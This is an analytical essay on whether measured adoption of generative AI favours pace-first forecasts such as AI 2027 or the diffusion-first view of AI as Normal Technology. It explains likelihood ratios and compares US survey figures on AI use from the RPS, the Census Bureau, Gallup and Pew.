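# What the measured speed of generative AI adoption says about pace-first and diffusion-first AI futures

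## Two accounts of the AI future and why both appeal to adoption data

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to instructions. It reached a mass audience in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and the underlying models have improved quickly since. Forecasters disagree about what will determine when the technology changes economies and societies on a large scale. In the pace-first account, the timing depends mainly on how fast the models improve, while in the diffusion-first account it depends mainly on how fast people and organisations adopt AI and reorganise around it. Neither camp uses these labels for itself.

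Each account has a standard text from April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story, with dates, that runs from clumsy AI agents in 2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all mental work. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published less than two weeks later, argues that AI is normal in the way electricity and the internet are, which makes it transformative but not akin to a separate species. *Understanding AI as a social technology* notes that the columnist Ezra Klein has used the pair to represent two visions of the coming years. Much of the public argument now follows the same division.

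In December 2026 the strongest public models work as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mathematicians have used AI to settle famous open problems, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. These capabilities don't measure how many people use such models, or for what.

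### From a capability to a changed profession

*Capability* is what a model can do in a test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. For example, a model given the terms of a sale might write a contract that an experienced lawyer would accept. *Deployment* means making the capability available in a product, as when a software company builds a drafting tool on the model and offers it to law firms. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology, as when one law firm buys the tool. *Diffusion* is the process by which adoption spreads and use deepens across a society. For contracts, it would include other firms adopting the tool, partners changing what they charge for a draft, and bar associations deciding who is responsible for the tool's mistakes.

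Long delays are possible even after a firm has bought an AI tool. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes several. Lawyers on opposite sides of a merger try to outmaneuver each other in the wording, so easier drafting may lead to longer contracts rather than cheaper deals. Merger agreements had already grown from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016. And even if AI could instantly draft 50 perfect provisions, each party would still need time to read them and work out how they affected its interests.

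Curl and colleagues concede that this last limit would disappear if people stopped insisting on oversight, and that many Americans already accept privacy policies without reading them. They attribute this acceptance to weak bargaining power, and they describe their wish to keep humans involved as a normative position rather than an empirical claim. Part of the friction is therefore a choice, and a client under enough pressure to cut costs might stop insisting on oversight.

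### The pace-first account

Well before *AI 2027*, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) made this argument in his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He told readers to trust the trendlines because developers had kept scaling models up, and the models had kept passing tests years before most people expected. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) lists this among his main claims. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later reviewed the forecasts that gave dates and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

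AI research matters so much in this account because a company that automates it can use the resulting system to develop the next model, without any outside customer having to adopt anything. Aschenbrenner also imagined a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a firm could take on like a remote employee, without redesigning its work first. Such a system would remove much of the usual delay even for ordinary businesses.

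*AI 2027* illustrates the mechanism with a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on models that speed up its own research. The more of that research it automates, the faster it progresses. The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

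The AI 2027 scenario does not depend on wide public use of AI along the way. It predicted that in 2025 consumer agents would struggle to win widespread use, while coding and research agents, out of public focus, would begin to transform their professions. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, marked both predictions as roughly right in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Thin consumer use of agents in 2025 therefore does not refute the scenario, because it was part of the forecast.

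Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. The two camps disagree about the scenario's mechanism, which could be right even if the dates are wrong.

The same team replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper disputes six of the pair's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse once it exists. The deepest disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The team expects this loop to begin in the next 2 to 10 years and thinks it would make arguments about what AI cannot do moot.

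### The diffusion-first account

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton when they wrote the essay, start from the theory of how innovations spread. They divide the path from research to social effect into four stages, two of development and two of diffusion. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides on the essay, gives an example of each.

| Stage | What happens | Narayanan's example | In contract drafting |
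|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models | A model can write a sound contract |
| Product innovation | Companies turn capabilities into products | An AI code editor | A software company sells a drafting tool |
| Early adoption | People try the products and learn to use them | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | A firm buys the tool and its lawyers learn where it fails |
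| Structural adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change to suit | Extreme personalisation | The profession changes its fees, training and rules |

Each stage has its own speed limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote five months after the essay to clear up misreadings, treats the last stage as the least predictable. It notes that users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while institutional reform is much less certain. Its example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

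Their central thesis is that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. A model that drafts flawless contracts in a laboratory has not yet saved a client money or put a bad clause into a signed agreement. Firms, courts, insurers and legislators can all shape what happens between the laboratory and the client, so they think people should worry less about the speed of development and more about this later stage. "Deployed" here means put to actual use. Elsewhere in the guide, the authors insist that "deployment is not diffusion" and use "deployment" to mean only the release of a capability in a product.

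Kapoor and Narayanan use slow diffusion to support their forecast about jobs and growth, but not their view on misuse. They wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can build up its defences.

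The essay's authors expect AI's impacts to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in the essay surged, and the authors told their new sympathisers that they had probably misunderstood it. They added that, by the same reasoning, a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

They do not expect the effects to be small either, and they place their expectations about labour at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. But they expect transformative effects to arrive slowly, "on the timescale of decades", as the essay is quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of its assumptions. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint article by the two teams, contrasts gradual, year-on-year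 economic improvement with a radically transformed world within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply around the time that AI automates AI research.

The two accounts disagree about whether better AI can remove the obstacles to its own use. Narayanan and Kapoor say it cannot, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. A better drafting model, for example, does not change the rules on who may practise law. *AI 2027* expects systems so capable that past experience of such obstacles no longer applies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

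### Disagreement about the present

The two camps disagree even about how fast people are taking up AI now. Many commentators describe its adoption as the fastest on record, often with a chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users. Narayanan and Kapoor "completely disagree", and they complain that each side grows more certain of its own reading as evidence comes in.

Their main objection is that people count access as use. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but adoption depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The pair make a similar point about medicine. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that included software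 that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

The example of the thinking models gives some support to both accounts. The guide also reports that GPT-5 dramatically increased the use of such models by choosing automatically when to think at length. Users no longer had to learn to choose one themselves, so at least some barriers to use can fall as quickly as a company can ship an update. Barriers like those in air traffic control cannot be removed this way.

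Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation for why adoption feels so fast. In the 1990s, expensive computers and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet before they had to decide much about it. AI products reach everyone at once, and people must keep deciding whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that removing this bottleneck probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it made diffusion feel dramatically faster.

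In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor promised an in-depth analysis of the speed of diffusion, but as of August 2026 their list of their most important essays contained no such study. The closest is *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2026), in which they call adoption in software engineering "exceptionally rapid" but argue that it has changed final output far less than the volume of code. They cite research on 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines written but only 30% more software releases. This fits their framework, but in this profession they no longer question how fast adoption is, only how much it changes.

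The *AI 2027* team has used revenue to study adoption. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) models the revenue of the leading AI company as a function of capability. It reports that revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. If that relation held, paid use would follow capability with little delay, which is roughly what a pace-first reader expects. The paper gives this method less weight than its preferred one, which uses how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It also warns that revenue depends on other factors, such as profit margins and how much computing power goes to customers.

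Capability and revenue both rose throughout these years, and two rising series will fit a neat curve whether or not one drives the other. The team's own grading of 2025 suggests a looser link. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while the quantitative measures taken together moved at only about 65% of the predicted pace.

Most of the direct evidence on adoption comes from neither camp, and both can cite the same figure. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI among individuals in the United States at 62% in May 2026. A pace-first reader can see remarkable speed in that figure, since ChatGPT had been released only three and a half years earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know how many of those people used generative AI on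 a given day, and what they did with it.

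## Stating in advance what each account predicts about adoption

Supporters of either account can cite a figure like 62% because neither account rules it out. An observation favours one account only if it was more probable under that account than under the other. People who see the data first tend to conclude that their own view predicted it, so it helps to write down the probabilities beforehand.

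Specific written predictions also let readers see which parts of a view held up. In 2021, four years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call its forecasts of the technology "eerily accurate". But its forecasts of social impact were, on the whole, wrong in direction, as Kokotajlo conceded.

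### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation under one account divided by its probability under the other. A reader starts with some odds between the two accounts and multiplies them by this ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability if pace-first is right ÷ probability if diffusion-first is right)

In an invented example, a survey finds that half of all adults use generative AI every week, a result that had a probability of 0.8 under the pace-first account and 0.6 under the diffusion-first account. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.33, so a reader who began at even odds now has odds of 1.33 to 1, or a probability of about 57%, for the pace-first account. Although the result was likely under the pace-first account, the reader has moved only seven percentage points because it was fairly likely under the diffusion-first account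 too.

If five surveys all report the same thing, the last four add little to the first, because they ask similar people about the same products in the same year. After seeing the first survey, a reader should expect the others to agree with it whichever account is true. If the second result has a probability of 0.95 under both accounts, given the first, its ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 57%. Multiplying by 1.33 five times would give odds of about 4.2 to 1, or 81%, but that calculation is right only if the surveys are independent under each account.

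Different measures can overlap in the same way. When the AI 2027 team graded its own scenario, it combined AI companies' revenue and market valuations into one score. Investors value a company partly on its revenue, so a rise in both is weaker evidence for the scenario than a rise in two independent measures would be.

The texts that set out the two accounts date from 2024 and 2025, when some of the data already existed. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay discussing a survey from August 2024. They could fit their argument to that survey, so it is a weaker test of their view than data published after the essay.

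### Which claims the data can test

The pace-first account combines three claims. The first is that capability sets the timing of large effects. The second is that adoption grows soon after models improve. The third is that AI that speeds up AI research could matter before the wider economy adopts it. Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the others.

The diffusion-first account also combines three claims: AI must be deployed to have effects, people and organisations set the speed of deployment, and better models do not remove the main barriers.

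Adoption data are most useful for testing whether adoption follows capability closely and whether better models remove the barriers to adoption. The two accounts give nearly opposite answers. If firms that had ignored AI adopted it soon after a better model appeared, with no change in price, product or law, that would be hard to explain under the diffusion-first account.

The data can also provide some evidence of whether organisations determine how fast AI is adopted. Firms in the same country can buy the same models on the same day, so if some use AI heavily while similar firms barely use it, something besides the models' capability is affecting adoption. That comparison would not show how long the difference will last.

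The claim that capability sets the timing of large effects is harder to check, because a survey of users does not measure effects. Researchers need figures on output, wages and employment. Almost no data could refute the claim that effects need deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find their causal framework almost tautological, and they themselves consider it a very weak claim. They also exempt misuse from the argument about slow adoption.

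The level of adoption is very weak evidence for or against the pace-first claim about AI research. A laboratory that automated its own research would count as only one firm in a survey that counts each firm once, and its staff would be too few to noticeably affect a survey of workers. Adoption everywhere else could stay flat while the most important change was under way.

The evidence that would test it is scarce. *AI 2027* made predictions about "uplift", or how much AI speeds up its own development. In a 2026 exchange in his newsletter, Second Thoughts, Steve Newman pointed out that the *AI 2027* team's own grading gave uplift a score of only 17%. Eli Lifland replied that nobody can observe uplift directly, so any figure for it is an educated guess. He and Kokotajlo added that the score was low mostly because they now think AI was speeding up research less in April 2025 than they had assumed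 when they wrote the scenario. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a prediction should record the starting value along with the expected growth.

### Predictions for five observables

The table shows what each account predicts about things researchers can measure. *Intensity* is how much adopters use AI, for example the share of working hours they spend using it. *Integration* is how far a firm has built AI into its functions and changed how it works to suit.

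| Observable | If the pace-first account is right | If the diffusion-first account is right | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people using AI | Rises quickly as models improve, though the research route does not need wide public use | Can also rise quickly, because trying a cheap chatbot takes little effort | Poorly |
| Share of firms using AI | Rises with capability, or lags until AI can work like a remote employee and then jumps | Rises gradually over many years, with regulated industries behind | Poorly for now, well once such AI exists |
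| Intensity | Users hand over more of their working hours with each generation of models | Stays low long after people first try AI, and grows as they learn where it helps | Moderately |
| Integration | Newer systems need less redesign of work, so firms integrate them faster | Stays slow and uneven, because firms must change roles, rules and habits | Moderately |
| Response to better models | Use climbs soon after a gain in capability, most of all in tasks that earlier models failed | Little changes unless price, product design or rules change too | Best of the five |

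Neither camp has approved these entries, and a different reading of the texts could support others. The last row is the most useful but also the easiest to misread. Companies often change the product along with the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, so use might surge after a release because the product became more convenient.

Economic statistics have a similar weakness as a test. The journalist Derek Thompson looked at average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he concluded that the results so far were what one would expect from a normal general-purpose technology.

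That is true, but the other camp expects much the same at this stage. In their joint Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both teams say that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, coordinate and work on its own at least as well as top humans. Until then, they expect that workers whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to move to other tasks, and that industries will hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust the systems. A calm labour market in 2026 is therefore about equally likely under both accounts, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1.

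### A lag and then a jump

Aschenbrenner gave a reason to expect firms to adopt AI slowly even if it is about to transform the economy. In "From GPT-4 to AGI," the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the models that come before the drop-in remote worker take a lot of "schlep," or tedious work changing workflows and building infrastructure, before a firm can profit from them. The drop-in worker would spare firms most of this work.

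Aschenbrenner listed three abilities that models still lacked in 2024. The first was absorbing a company's documents and history, as a new hire does in the first month. The second was working on a problem for the equivalent of weeks, instead of the minutes they could then manage. The third was using a computer as a person does, with its email, shared documents and video calls. He thought developers might solve these problems faster than firms could integrate the intermediate models. If so, firms would still be struggling with older AI when the drop-in worker arrived. The economic value of AI would then jump, an effect he called a "sonic boom".

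On this argument, slow uptake by firms is expected under a pace-first view too, which weakens one of the most natural tests of the two accounts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose slow uptake has a probability of 0.9 under the diffusion-first account and 0.3 under a simple pace-first view, in which adoption closely follows capability at every stage. A reader who started at even odds and then saw slow uptake would lower the probability of the pace-first view to 25%. If the pace-first view included the lag, the probability of slow uptake under it might be 0.8, and the same reader would lower the view's probability only to 47%.

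Anyone who uses the lag to explain slow uptake must also treat fast uptake as weaker evidence for the pace-first view. If the view with the lag gives slow uptake a probability of 0.8, it gives fast uptake only 0.2, against 0.1 for the diffusion-first account. Fast uptake would then raise a reader's confidence in the pace-first view from 50% to 67%, compared with 88% for the simple version without the lag.

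The view can be tested because Aschenbrenner expected such workers by 2027 and described them in some detail. If AI fits his description and firms still need many years to put it to work, his argument about integration is wrong. Agents that finish a day's software work already meet part of the description, so this test may not be far off. It needs an agreed deadline so that supporters can't postpone the jump forever, perhaps two or three years after the first agents that can join a firm and complete projects lasting weeks.

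Some evidence could count against him sooner. His argument implies that integration gets easier as models come closer to the drop-in worker. If a firm has to redesign its work as much for the agents of 2026 as it did for the chatbots of 2023, integration is not getting easier. He also expected that the economic value generated by models would very soon be growing tenfold every year or two, so flat spending on AI would be a bad sign for his view even before the jump was due.

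None of these would refute the separate claim about AI research. Aschenbrenner accepted that regulation or social choices could slow the rollout in medicine and law, but held that automating AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then solve the remaining problems.

The diffusion-first account also makes few predictions that could prove it wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor told the AI 2027 team that the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025. They declined to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think such forecasting makes sense only within the other worldview. The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get a timeline from them, and guessed at a delay of 50 to 100 years from their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification. The joint article does give one clear condition for failure. Both teams agree that if someone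 develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

### Whether the fastest or the slowest adopters matter

In the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the fullest case against the prediction that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cited a hospital sepsis-detection tool that missed two thirds of cases in practice. They concluded that AI would continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

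Alexander answers that they were looking at the most conservative actors, while the most aggressive ones will set the speed. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan can just type the plan in. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He thinks this happened because language models are general and somewhat humanlike, so a lawyer can consult one as he would a paralegal.

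This is a good objection to using hospital software as a guide to chatbots, but a weaker one to the diffusion-first account as a whole, because a doctor can consult a chatbot without the hospital changing how it works. The 76% is also far higher than the American Medical Association's figure of about 12% for second opinions from a chatbot, so the two surveys very likely measure different behaviours. A prediction about "use" is therefore of little value unless it specifies the kind of use.

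Alexander also doubts that time spent is the right measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. He suggests looking at what people are willing to pay instead. But anyone who dismisses low hours as evidence against the pace-first account should also dismiss high hours as evidence for it, unless someone says in advance how large a rise the account predicts.

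The adopters who matter most in his own scenario are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories face little regulation and know how to use AI, so the usual barriers hardly apply to them. He argues that once they have superintelligence, it could help them overcome barriers elsewhere, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this step because they think many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. They thought the reply mostly failed to address their position, and they declined to answer it point by point.

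*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, came closer to a shared test. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, granted that AI would take a long time to replace every job, because the most cautious adopters in fields like medicine and law would hold it back. She asked where the first explosive consequences might appear, especially from harmful uses that regulation and customers' preferences do not restrain. An average adoption rate is little help in answering that. It would be more useful to measure how far ahead the fastest adopters are. For ordinary business, one could also check whether they are taking customers from slower rivals, a route to rapid change that *Lab vs. Life* compares to Uber's disregard for taxi laws.

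Cotra's main fear was that AI's effects would come late and all at once. AI companies might apply their systems almost entirely to further research and sell just enough products to keep investors interested. They would not bother to perfect a personal assistant if it would be much easier to build after the research had taken off. Outsiders would then see mediocre products and modest use shortly before a sudden change. Narayanan thought this scenario unlikely because he believes that much of the learning has to happen through deployment. He also thought that companies had already put more effort into products than they had hoped to.

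They did agree on what would settle part of the dispute. Cotra imagined having full access to the companies' internal records and finding that staff deferred to AI across broad areas, for example by letting it lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan said that this would substantially change his views. He said much the same about the release, in 2025 or 2026, of a general-purpose assistant that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. These tests are more useful than another survey of how many people have tried a chatbot, but people outside the companies can check only the second one.

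### The search for agreed indicators

Narayanan proposed testing whole worldviews by having people with different views each derive a set of predictions, gather data on all of them, and use human judgement to decide which view fits best. The Golden Gate Institute for AI has tried to help the two camps find their main points of disagreement and agree on indicators. Narayanan and Kapoor took part in several such efforts.

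Near-term indicators have been hard to find. In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. In the resulting joint article, they wrote that they expect the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was then 2030, and Lifland's was 2035.

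If the two teams expect the same things until 2029, adoption data from 2023 to 2026 can do little to distinguish their views. Newman wrote that the two views do not diverge until strong AGI. Lifland objected that, taken literally, this would mean there would be no evidence until then. He expected plenty of evidence before strong AGI, but thought it would need careful interpretation and worried that people would not change their minds. Newman then softened the sentence to say that the views do not diverge much.

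The same exchange shows how people can draw opposite conclusions from a number they agree on. Lifland thought the growth in AI companies' revenue should outweigh stories about firms struggling to integrate AI. Newman put the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion, which he found extraordinarily high for such a young technology but also extremely low given how well the models did on tests. Whether $60 billion counts as fast adoption depends on whether it is compared with revenue from earlier technologies or with what the models seem able to do, and the two men had not chosen a comparison beforehand.

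Revenue is also an imperfect measure of use. A commenter from the research group Epoch AI, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor at AI as Normal Technology, cited revenue growth as evidence that they underestimated diffusion. But he conceded that customers may pay for subscriptions they hardly use, and that bills can rise because models produce more text for the same question.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. They mean that one is about equally probable under both accounts, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same is true of a disappointing model. On their view, then, the tests have to come from what happens after a capability exists, so adoption data has more weight for judging their account than for judging the pace-first one.

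Their remark applies best to higher scores on ordinary tests. They cannot mean every possible breakthrough, since Narayanan told Cotra that a reliable general assistant would change his evaluation, and they both accept that recursive self-improvement would make their view more likely to be wrong. They want to turn their project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into a warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to have transformative effects in a particular field. They expect each threshold crossed to test their claim about barriers outside the technology harder. If agents crossed the threshold for legal work and law firms still changed little over the next few years, that would favour the diffusion-first account, while rapid change would favour the pace-first one.

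## Counting the people who use generative AI

Surveys of Americans in 2026 put the share who use AI anywhere from 16% to 65%, but they mostly measured different things. Some asked workers and others all adults. Some counted anyone who used AI a few times a year, while others counted only people who had used it in the past week or who used it daily.

### The Real-Time Population Survey

The figure of 62% for May 2026 comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a US labour-market survey that has run since 2020 and has included questions about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. In each wave, the survey company Qualtrics collects answers online from about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64, drawn from a panel of about 15 million people who take surveys for small payments. The panel is not a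 random sample of the country, so Qualtrics invites people in proportions that match the population on sex, age, race, education, income and region. The economists who run the survey then give more weight to answers from under-represented groups so that the sample matches the government's Current Population Survey.

Employed people answer two questions, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a similar one about their life outside work. Everyone else answers a single question about whether they use it at all. Anyone who answers yes to any of these counts as a user, and none of the questions specifies a period of time. The economists publish the results in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and two companion series, *Adoption Rate Outside of Work* and *Adoption Rate Overall*.

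| Quarter | For work (% of employed adults) | Outside work (% of all adults 18–64) | For any purpose (% of all adults 18–64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 33.3 | 36.0 | 44.6 |
| Q4 2024 | 31.0 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7 | 41.9 | 48.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4 | 48.6 | 54.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 55.9 |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4 | 51.3 | 57.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 61.8 |

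In mid-November 2026, the May wave was still the newest one on the tracker that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab maintains.

Some of these people use generative AI only occasionally. In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of workers said they used it for their jobs, but only 39.2% had done so in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* That was up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024.

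People who take paid online surveys may be keener on new software than others of the same age and education, and weighting can't correct for that. Bick and colleagues answer that the RPS closely matches government surveys on hours, earnings and other measures they did not design it to match. They also found about the same share of ChatGPT users as the Pew Research Center, which recruits people from a random sample of home addresses and includes some without internet access.

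That is reassuring about 2024, but a gap has since appeared between the surveys on use at work. Pew found in February 2026 that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, compared with 43.4% in the RPS that quarter. Pew asked only about chatbots and included workers over 64, which may explain some of the difference, but the true level could still be a few points below the RPS figure. A constant bias in the RPS would affect its estimate of growth less than its estimate of the level.

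### A fall in one quarter

Use at work fell from 33.3% to 31.0% between August and November 2024, while use outside work rose. The online appendix to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that the surveys covered 3,238 employed people in August and 3,697 in November. If the true rate had not changed, random samples of that size would differ by less than about 2.2 points 19 times out of 20. The 2.3-point fall is just outside that range, but weighting makes the estimates less precise than this calculation assumes, so the fall may well be noise.

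The share of workers who used generative AI every workday fell further, from 12.1% to 9.1%. A drop that large is harder to attribute to chance, but the breakdown of answers had also changed. In November the economists separated people who had used it on one day in the past week from those who had used it on several. If respondents saw the new choice, some who used it on most days may have picked "several" instead of rounding up to "every day" as before.

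Quarterly rises need the same caution. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reported that use at work grew most in the last quarter of 2025, by 3.4 points, compared with 2.3 in the quarter before and 2.7 in the quarter after. Differences that small could easily be noise, so they are poor evidence that a particular model or product sped up adoption. The 14-point rise over the six quarters after the dip is far too large to dismiss as noise.

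Bick and colleagues have also revised their early figures. They first reported, in the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), that 28.1% of workers used generative AI in August 2024, but they now put the figure for the same survey at 33.3%. They had originally asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked about use only if the answer was yes. In August 2025 they randomly gave some respondents this version and others a version that began with use. In the first group, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. The researchers suspect that some people denied having heard of it because they guessed this would mean fewer questions.

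They therefore raised the 2024 figures by 5 or 6 points. Comparing the original 28.1% with the latest 45.2% gives a rise of 17 points, but about 5 of those come from the correction. Statisticians use the term *series break* for a change in wording or sample that makes earlier and later figures incomparable.

### Asking about tasks

In its March 2026 household survey, the Census Bureau instead asked workers whether they had used AI on the job for each of 11 tasks. About 55% had used it for at least one, according to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*. That is about 12 points more than the RPS found in the same quarter.

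A list of tasks gives people more chances to say yes. The most common task was searching for information or technical help, which 37% of workers had used AI for, so another 18% had used it only for other tasks. Those tasks included writing (32% of workers), generating ideas (32%), summarising or translating (31%) and administrative work (27%). Someone who once had a chatbot shorten an email may not think of that as using generative AI "for your job", but will probably remember it when asked about writing.

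The Census Bureau also defined AI more broadly. Its examples included machine learning and voice recognition, so a nurse who dictates notes could count as a user without ever using a chatbot.

The two surveys' estimates are much closer for use in the last week. Of the 55% of workers who had used AI for any listed task, 24% had used it every day that week and another 46% had used it on at least one day but not every day. Together they make up about 38% of all workers, close to the RPS figure of 39.2% a few months later. Some of this agreement could be luck, because the surveys differ in timing and definitions. But it suggests that much of the gap between them comes from people who use AI rarely, or who don't think of what they do as using it. By the same calculation, about 13% of all workers used AI every day that week.

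The Census Bureau asked last week's users how many extra hours they would have needed to finish their work without AI.

| Answer | Share of workers who used AI in the last week |
|---|---|
| AI meant extra time | 3% |
| No time saved | 10% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

The question asked about time saved across all of a person's work, but CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* described these as savings on each task, which would make them enormous. Of the workers who had used generative AI in the previous week, 30% reported saving three hours or more, or roughly 12% of all workers. These figures rely on people's own estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI.

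### Gallup, Pew and Epoch AI

Gallup has asked about AI at work since 2023. It asks employees how often they use AI in their role and offers seven answers from "daily" to "never", according to eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025). Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year as a user. By that definition, 21% of employees used AI in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and 53% did in August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. In the August survey, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily.

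Daily use grew from 12% in autumn 2025 to 13% in February 2026, 15% in the second quarter and 16% in August. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February. In a random sample of that size, chance would usually shift a figure of 13% by less than half a point, so these small increases are more reliable than similar ones in the RPS. Gallup's data also run three months past the latest RPS wave.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks a third survey of use at work, by Hartley and colleagues, which has recently shown a decline. The other two surveys are independent, one of them is very large, and both show a rise, so together they are better evidence. The disagreement is still a reason not to rely on any single source.

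*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults of all ages. About half (49%) used chatbots, including 24% who used them every day. Overall use in the RPS was nearly 9 points higher in the same quarter, probably in large part because the RPS leaves out people over 64. Roughly three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew that they never use chatbots.

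Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) shows that the share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23%, 34% and then 44% in 2026. Until 2025, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, but in 2026 it asked about several chatbots together. Because of this change, the earlier growth is a safer guide than the exact size of the latest increase.

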